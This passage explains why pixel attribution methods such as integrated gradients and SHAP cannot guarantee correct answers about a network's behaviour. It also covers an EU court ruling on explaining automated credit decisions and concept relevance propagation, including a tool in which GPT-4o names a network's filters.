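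Bilodeau and colleagues express the result in the language of statistical tests. A user looks at the attribution and decides whether the model has behaviour A or behaviour B near the image. Let p be the probability of recognising A correctly and q the probability of recognising B correctly, each for the least favourable model with that behaviour. Then, whatever rule the user applies,

p ≤ 1 − q

If a user always recognises B, they can't be sure of recognising A. Tossing a coin gives p = q = 0.5, and no rule based only on these attributions can guarantee a better combination of p and q.

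This result, like the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues about visualisations, concerns only guarantees, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks. They trained ten networks on each of three image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. They used the attributions to predict whether brightening or darkening a pixel would raise the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME also did little better than guessing on images, but sometimes did much better on tabular data.

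The experiment was a harsh test of saliency maps in one respect, because it did not check whether they are right about whole regions. People look at whether a map marks, for example, the kettle or the stove. They seldom care about a single pixel, whose effect on a CNN's output is usually tiny.

### Narrower questions and repeated runs

Plain gradients can reliably be used to tell whether a sufficiently small change to a pixel would noticeably affect the score. This follows from the definition of a gradient, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods cannot guarantee even this. How small the change must be depends on the network. For the pixel at 0.51 in the earlier example, the zero gradient is correct only down to a brightness of 0.5.

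Gradients can also be used to compare two classes. The gradient of the "teapot" score minus the "kettle" score shows which small changes to the image would favour one label over the other. Changing a pixel that raises both scores equally has no effect on this difference. This comparison is closer to what people mean when they ask why the network chose "kettle", but it still applies only to small changes.

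For larger changes, the safest method is to make the change and run the network again, as Zeiler and Fergus did when they slid a grey square over a photograph. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs a guarantee would take. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels, and the question is whether changing them by 5% can alter the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody can check a whole photograph this way. A BagNet avoids the problem because its class score, unlike an ordinary CNN's, is an exact sum over patches.

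European law also distinguishes between having an algorithm and understanding a decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as insufficient. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that she was entitled to an explanation. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used and how, and merely handing over an algorithm is not enough. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, adds that a detailed description of every step would not be enough either.

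According to the press release, it could also be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company can find this out by rerunning the assessment with the different data. Reading the answer off a set of Shapley values would be risky, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no guarantee is possible for those attributions.

### Naming the filters behind one prediction

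A saliency map shows which parts of an image mattered to a prediction, but not what the network detected there. If the map marks a lizard's back, the network may have responded to its outline, its scales or its colour. Some methods therefore trace a prediction back only as far as a layer inside the network and rank that layer's filters by how much they contributed.

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) passes the class score backwards through the network, and the share each unit receives is its relevance. In the basic version, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they added to its sum. If a unit has a relevance of 8, and its sum is made up of 3 from a fur detector and 1 from an eye detector, the fur detector gets 6 and the eye detector gets 2. A filter's relevance is the total across all positions in its feature map. CRP then shows images where the same filter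 was most relevant to the prediction, so that a person can guess what it detects.

This goes further than the usual pictures of filters because it accounts for how later layers used the response to this image. But the shares depend on the rule. If the eye detector had added −1 instead of 1, the sum would be 2, and the same rule would give the fur detector 12 and the eye detector −4. In networks with rectifiers and no added constants, the basic version gives the same pixel map as gradient × input, as Adebayo and colleagues note, so it shares that method's weaknesses.

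Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025), in *LLEXICORP*, hand the last step to a language model, GPT-4o. It names each filter from its example images, relates the name to the marked region of the photograph, and writes a summary. For a photograph that VGG-16 classified as an American chameleon with 86.11% confidence, the summary listed five filters:

| Name from the language model | Share of relevance |
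|---|---|
| Lizards | 40.62% |
| Elongated shapes with distinct edges | 21.35% |
| Elongated green leaves or stems | 21.29% |
| Rough, scaly texture | 8.60% |
| Circular holes or openings | 8.14% |

This is much closer to an explanation than a map of bright pixels. It includes the leaves around the animal, which a person looking only at the lizard would miss. However, the five shares add up to exactly 100%, so they must be shares of the five chosen filters' combined contribution. They don't show how much the rest of the layer contributed, and VGG-16's later layers have 512 filters each.

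The names have the same problems as any filter names based on a few extreme images, and the language model adds another. In a photograph of a cheeseburger, the third most relevant filter had example images of wooden sticks and matches, and it responded to the French fries. GPT-4o explained that the fries made the network more confident because they are often served with cheeseburgers. That may be true, but GPT-4o was given only images, names and relevance scores, not the weights that connect the filter to "cheeseburger". It was also instructed to treat a concept absent from the image as irrelevant to the prediction, even though CRP had already calculated that the filter was relevant. This instruction leads to the wrong conclusion if the filter responds to something that nobody has recognised.

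To evaluate the texts, Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate explanations for eight images. Such ratings can show whether people find an explanation clear and consistent with the pictures. To test whether the fries helped the network recognise the cheeseburger, someone would have to switch off the filter, or cover the fries, and see whether the score falls.
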